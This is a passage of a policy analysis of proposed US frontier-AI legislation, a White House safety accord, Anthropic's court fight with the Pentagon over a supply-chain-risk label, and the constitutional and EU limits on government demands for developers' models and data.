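Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to hand over much more. On request, a developer would have to give the Energy Department whatever the department needs for the testing programme, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect this material or whether other agencies may use it, which is a serious omission given how valuable the files are.

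The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also require the Energy Department to propose options for preventing or managing *artificial superintelligence*, which the bill defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. The options include "potential nationalization", but Congress would need to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

### Who would do the testing?

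Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, and give each developer a formal report. The two House texts would instead have the government license private companies, called *independent verification organisations*, to examine developers.

The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The verifier would mainly assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

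That standard could permit great danger. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model would pass. In practice, nobody can estimate the benefits or the expected damage well, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely.

The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. Losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work, because people harmed by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

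A commentary in Policy Gradients supports this arrangement on the grounds that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is less convinced. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), she points out that very few organisations can audit a frontier developer today. She argues that government testers could start sooner and be more independent, since there are only about five such developers.

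### Why does a test without a veto depend on the tester's capacity?

Khan's paper examines a proposal with the same name, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026. The proposal would eventually require the most capable models to be tested at CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

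The test carries no veto, so it can influence a developer only through its findings, which the developer would have to publish along with an explanation of its response. A developer that ignored a serious warning might lose customers, and the warning could count against it in a later lawsuit. If CAISI does not finish testing in time, there may be no findings to publish.

If five developers each submitted a new model every two months, CAISI would finish evaluating only four of every five at its past pace of about two a month. The fifth would reach the public without a completed test, and it would probably be one of the most capable, since those take longest to examine. A developer could also make an unfinished test more likely by submitting its model when CAISI was busy.

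Khan suggests either giving the centre enough money to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a short extension. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. Khan expects experts and secure computing sites to be harder to get than ordinary computing power.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem with capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating the Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions, even though that official must write most of the rules. Three sets of rules are due within 180 days. The bill funds this office only through registration fees, which cover the cost of registration. A slow start would delay the verifiers, but the Commerce Secretary could still suspend a model.

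### Who could stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an *imminent catastrophic risk*. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same scale of harm as in S.B. 53.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

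A court could review a provisional order only after the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so a similar suspension could end before any judge examined the evidence.

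Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal district judge in Washington before anyone suspended a model. According to CNA, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, pass the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after its experience in June. Its draft seems milder than the framework it published that month, which Khan describes as letting the government block or reverse releases that fail a test.

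Requiring a judge's approval first would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but the government might lose a day or more in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act faster, but it leaves too long a gap before a court can step in. A bill could instead let the Commerce Department act immediately but require it to get a judge's approval within, say, a week.

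Both texts would stop other parts of the government from suspending a model on these grounds. The FRONTIER Act expressly includes the president. But this rule applies only if officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid it by citing a different reason in an export-control letter, such as the danger that foreign laboratories would copy the model. The bill would therefore not fully protect a company from another letter like the one Anthropic received.

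### A dangerous finding a week before launch

Suppose a developer is large enough that every duty in all four bills applies to it, and the necessary offices and evaluators are in place. On a Monday, an outside test shows that its new model can break into power companies' networks without human help. The model has not escaped or harmed anyone, and the developer plans to release it the following Monday.

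Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run the test itself and would have to tell the developer what it found. The department could recommend safeguards, but a bad result would not make the release illegal. The bill bans a release only if the developer has failed to take part in the programme or hand over material such as training data, and that ban would apply even to a harmless model.

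The bill does not specify whether taking part means waiting for the tests to finish. If waiting is required, the Energy Department could delay the launch by prolonging the tests, because the bill sets no deadline for them.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, the verifier would include the finding in its report to CAISI. The developer would have to file an incident report only if the test counted as a failure of the model's safeguards. That report would be due within 15 days, or eight days after the launch, unless the failure put lives in imminent danger. The developer would also have to describe its risk assessment when it released the model. The U.S. attorney general or a state attorney general could ask a court to block the release if it would break the developer's own safety framework, but nobody could stop it just because the model was dangerous.

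Under the FRONTIER Act, if the verifier decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by Thursday. The Secretary could then suspend the launch immediately or limit it, for example to power companies that wanted to find weaknesses in their own systems.

But the law might not require a warning if the developer's own staff found the problem. A dangerous test result is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour deadline for incident reports would not apply. The developer must give its verifier information on request, but the bill does not clearly require it to volunteer a finding like this before launch. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to report such results to the verifier within a day or two.

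Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce. If it finished on a Monday and reported that Thursday, officials would have until the following Monday to prepare a case and get a judge's order. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so this is possible, but Commerce would need technical staff ready to explain the evidence.

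The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both depend on whether the risk is "imminent". An attack that cut off power could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but the developer might argue that its safeguards would stop customers from carrying one out. The Secretary or judge would then have to decide how likely someone was to bypass the safeguards, without an agreed way to measure that likelihood.

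### The dispute over state laws

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this included California's AB 2013 on training data. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

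Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". He argued that those laws now set a minimum standard and that Congress would turn it into a maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed preemption, though it welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk. Rep. Obernolte's office supports preemption, saying a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

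The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer state laws, but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as fraud laws. AB 2013 would probably survive, because most of the disclosures it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

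A state could argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the kind of laws the Act targets. The ban on state incident rules also applies to any AI model, so a state could not require reports from smaller developers the Act does not cover.

The bill's timetable could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The bill does not delay preemption, so it would start on the day the bill became law. Commerce would then have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce their own rules. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal. Congress could avoid it by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal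 one takes effect.

Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its draft bill would preempt some state laws, which is consistent with that position only if the bill counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The companies at the implementation meeting on 3 December were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA reports that they agreed to these milestones:

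- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The accord's main advantage is speed. Companies should have auditors about three months after signing it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give them a year to hire an auditor and longer to hire a licensed verifier.

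But the reported milestones do not require companies to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. If an auditor found the dangerous cyber ability a week before launch, the company could keep the result to itself and release the model on schedule. Officials who learned of it could send another export-control letter or try to persuade the company to wait, but the accord would give them no new power to stop the release.

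### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of the four proposals is close to becoming law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Great American AI Act never got past a discussion draft, and Anthropic's text was still a private draft in early November. Any bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

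The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to return. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports it. One of Fathom's founders earlier defended the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

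According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which would answer Carson's main objection. It would also require more incident reports, and it would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

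From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so a bill without Republican support would probably fail there. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", so losing Obernolte's support could hurt the bill's chances more than a stronger text would help them. But a new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties, and the separate American AI Security Act also has a Republican sponsor, so Trahan may be able to find other Republican partners.

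## Which rights limit these powers?

The US Constitution limits officials' power to demand information from AI developers, block their models or punish companies that resist. Courts have applied it to frontier AI mainly in xAI's unfinished challenge to California's training-data law and in Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, in which two courts reached opposite results. Predictions about how courts would treat most other demands rely on older cases about lawyers, hotels, pesticides and encryption.

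### Can the government make a developer speak?

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship, but it gives them little protection against having to state plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under this ruling, a government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services if the rule reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

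Two later cases show the limits of this rule. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law requiring clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court found the law probably unconstitutional because the notice concerned other providers' services and a controversial subject. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit found this reporting requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

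A requirement to disclose a model's training compute is easy to defend under *Zauderer*, since the developer only has to report a number about its own product. S.B. 53's requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments is more open to challenge. It makes a developer give its opinion on a disputed question, how likely its model is to contribute to mass deaths. The developer could compare this to the reports in *X Corp.* California's best reply is that the assessment concerns a product's physical danger, which makes it closer to a safety warning than to a position on political speech.

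No court has decided that question for AI. The judge in xAI's case made only a preliminary ruling, refusing to block a different law. Confidential reporting to an agency doesn't entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state lists of their major donors, even though the state did not intend to publish them.

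### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The government treated publication as an export that needed a licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, and found that the licence rule was a *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before it is published, which courts very rarely allow. However, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore persuasive but not binding precedent.

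The argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, because nobody reads billions of learned numbers the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works. Researchers can study weights with special tools, so publishing them can still communicate something. Even then, a government could say it was regulating what the model does. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

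Courts have not decided whether blocking the release of open weights is a prior restraint. In one of the closest AI rulings, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The ruling came at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death and did not address model weights.

If courts did treat a ban on publishing weights as a prior restraint, its legality would depend partly on procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the restriction is lawful. Anthropic's draft bill would meet this test because a judge would decide first, but the FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable because it delays court review of a suspension.

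A developer would have a harder time making the same claim if the government suspended its paid service, because it is selling access to a product and has not tried to publish the weights.

### Can officials inspect records on demand?

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show police their guest records on the spot, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4, holding that a business must have a chance to get *precompliance review*, in which a neutral decision-maker considers the demand before the business can face a penalty for refusing.

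An agency can easily satisfy *Patel* by sending a subpoena that the company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow. The rule has exceptions for emergencies and for "closely regulated" industries. By 2015 the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI development has no comparable history of close regulation, so the second exception probably doesn't apply.

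A developer would have a good argument under *Patel* against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's daily fines for withholding code, data or weights if the fines could start before a neutral party had considered the request. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a subpoena procedure.

Regular reports are much safer legally than inspections. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions to the Treasury, and quarterly risk summaries look similar to those reports. But bulk reports about customers can be too broad. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on all their local hosts every month. A demand for every cloud customer's records would face the same objection, while a report on one customer's huge training run would be easier to justify.

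The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to a developer that agrees to early access, because consent makes a search lawful. To challenge the access, the developer would have to show that officials had coerced it into agreeing.

### Does a developer own the secrets it hands over?

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when considering competitors' products and to publish some of it.

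Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. After 1978 the law explicitly allowed some use and disclosure. A company that submitted data under those terms, in return for permission to sell its pesticide, could not expect secrecy.

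Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model's design under a written promise of confidentiality, and the agency shows it to a competitor. Under *Monsanto*, the developer has a strong claim for payment. The claim would be weak if the developer had notice in the rules that officials might share the design with contractors. The terms of the secret framework under Executive Order 14409 therefore matter more to a developer than the general principle in *Monsanto*.

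Even a strong Fifth Amendment claim would protect a developer only partly, because a court would normally award money afterwards rather than order the government to stop the disclosure. If hackers stole the design from a poorly protected government system, the developer might get nothing under that claim, since careless security is probably not a taking. *Monsanto* also leaves open how much a state can demand just for letting a company sell its product. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. xAI makes a similar argument against California, but no court has accepted it for AI.

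### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 began using Claude Gov, a special version of Claude.

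Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over the military. Either side could reasonably have ended the relationship then, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

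Instead, on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a supplier that could let someone sabotage or manipulate government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat the company as both dangerous and essential.

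Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unconnected to the military. The four-page memo justifying the label was dated 2 March, three days after these announcements.

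### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
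|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated illegally | Claim rejected |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply | Any failings made no difference |
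| Effect | Stops the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence contracts |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied heavily on officials' own words. The Pentagon said in its memo that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". The government also gave up its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

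The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges also cited possible updates and past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

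Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority is right that a refusal can endanger an operation whatever the developer's motives. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could label almost any of these developers a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it, so a refusal would not necessarily surprise it.

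The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic is a supply chain risk, but not the disagreement about constitutional rights. On due process, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That decision requires officials to give a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before applying such a label, unless they show a particular need for urgency. Five weeks later, the panel in Anthropic's case said that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning weakens the right to be heard, because officials who have already made up their minds can always say that a hearing would not have changed their decision.

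On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

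### Retaliation by a government with several roles

The US government buys Anthropic's models and tests them before release, and in June 2026 it decided who could use them. A company that annoys officials in one of these government roles may suffer for it when the government acts in another.

The First Amendment's protection of the company depends partly on whether the government is acting as a customer or a regulator. When it acts as a customer, courts use a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) to weigh a contractor's free speech against the government's need to manage its work. When it acts as a regulator, it gets much less leeway. Lin treated the February measures as regulation because an ordinary customer can't forbid other companies to trade with its supplier. She added that Anthropic would win under either test. By the same logic, officials who blocked a model's release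 to punish criticism would be acting as regulators.

Anthropic could prove retaliation in California because officials had announced their motives on social media. It would be much harder for a company to prove that officials had slowed a classified test or rejected a trusted partner because of the company's speech. Lin also distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case, in which an executive order survived despite hostile remarks because the government would have issued it anyway for security reasons. An official who wrote a plausible technical memo before acting and said nothing in public would be much more likely to win.

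Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that letting officials help choose early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. No public evidence shows that the June suspension of Anthropic's models was revenge for the February dispute. Officials gave a security reason for the suspension, and agencies had been eager to use Mythos in April.

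But fear of retaliation can silence companies even if officials never retaliate. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. At a hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Could users' conversations reach the government?

Early testing normally needs no customer data, because the testers write their own prompts. Officials are more likely to see users' information when they investigate a jailbreak or an attack, since the developer's logs may record who typed what. The abandoned cloud rule would also have created records of customers' identities.

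Agencies can already get chat records by ordinary means. In 2025, federal investigators in a child-abuse case used a warrant to obtain OpenAI's information about a ChatGPT user. Private lawsuits can also expose users' conversations. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, although the users were not parties to the case.

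American law protects some of this information much better than the rest. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), bank customers have no Fourth Amendment right in the records their bank keeps about them, and a cloud customer's name and payment details seem similar. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone-location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. Long conversations with a chatbot can reveal even more, so *Carpenter* is probably the better comparison for them, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

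Developers can sometimes go to court on their users' behalf, but a developer that works with the government voluntarily has less reason to do so. A testing agreement should therefore bar agencies from receiving users' data without the legal process they would otherwise need.

### Could early access help a state watch its citizens?

The Pentagon refused a contract that banned mass surveillance of Americans. It said the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. The refusal is well documented, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon used Claude for such surveillance or planned to.

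Those legal limits still allow the government to do a lot. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought commercial phone-location data, including Americans' data, and did not think it needed a warrant to do so. "All lawful uses" could therefore include using AI to combine purchased location records with public posts and other data.

Staff shortages currently limit what agencies can do with such data. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each file could read about 12,000 files a year, so reading one file on each of about 340 million Americans would take some 28,000 analysts a full year. A government with enough chips could use a capable model to process all of those files much faster. The Fourth Amendment mainly restricts how agencies collect information and places far fewer limits on how they analyse what they already hold.

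An agency doesn't need early access to do this, since it could buy a publicly available model a few weeks later. But a model supplied for testing might have weaker safeguards and no contractual ban on surveillance. The danger is that an agency could quietly keep such a model for its own operations. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the unpublished framework may forbid it.

Citizens would struggle to challenge such use in court, because people who don't know that an agency is watching them usually can't prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a surveillance lawsuit because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

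### How does the EU limit its own officials?

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules for officials who demand information. When the European Commission requests documents from a developer of general-purpose models, it must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. Article 78 allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. They must protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

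These rules reflect *proportionality*, the general principle of EU law that a measure must go no further than its purpose requires. For example, if a targeted search of the training data would answer the Commission's question, a developer could argue that demanding a full copy was disproportionate.

The Commission must share its preliminary findings with a developer and let it respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul other binding decisions. A decision stays in force during the case, but the court can suspend it if the developer shows urgent need. A "simple" request is harder to challenge because it does not oblige the developer to answer.

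In a 2020 competition case against Meta, the European Commission demanded company documents that contained certain search terms. Meta objected that the search would also catch private material, such as employees' medical information. The president of the General Court suspended the demand for sensitive documents until both sides had a secure system in which a few officials could view them with Meta's lawyers present. In 2023 the court upheld the Commission's demand with that arrangement in place. The same method would suit training data that contains users' conversations.

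European safeguards are weaker where secret services are involved, because the AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception of communications needs independent approval at the start, supervision while it continues and a review afterwards.

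### Which protections would help?

The main proposals address different harms, and each has a gap.

| Protection | Harm it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for trusted partners | Favouritism and hidden retaliation | Officials can still apply vague criteria unfairly |
| Limits on the purpose of access | Agencies using a test model for surveillance or sharing its secrets | Outsiders cannot see whether agencies obey |
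| Logs of who used the model and how | Misuse by individual officials | Someone independent must read them |
| Fast appeal to a judge | Mistaken or vindictive suspensions | Does not help people who never learn of the decision |
| Regular reports to the legislature | Secret expansion of the programme | Legislators depend on what agencies report |

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on a partner's function, such as running critical infrastructure. A judge reviewing a rejection could then check it against those criteria.

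A simple purpose limit could allow an agency to use a model it received for testing only to measure the model's abilities and safeguards, and require it to delete any copy afterwards. To use the model in operations, the agency would need a separate contract, and the developer could then negotiate limits openly, as Anthropic tried to do.

An appeal would be useful only if it were decided within days. The judge could examine classified evidence in private and give the company an unclassified summary. Reports to Congress could include basic figures on testing, the number of partners rejected, and any operational use, with secret details in a classified annex.

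Developers have lawyers and can defend their own rights, but users and citizens mostly cannot. Purpose limits and independently checked logs therefore matter most to users and citizens, because these protections work without anyone having to discover the misuse and sue.
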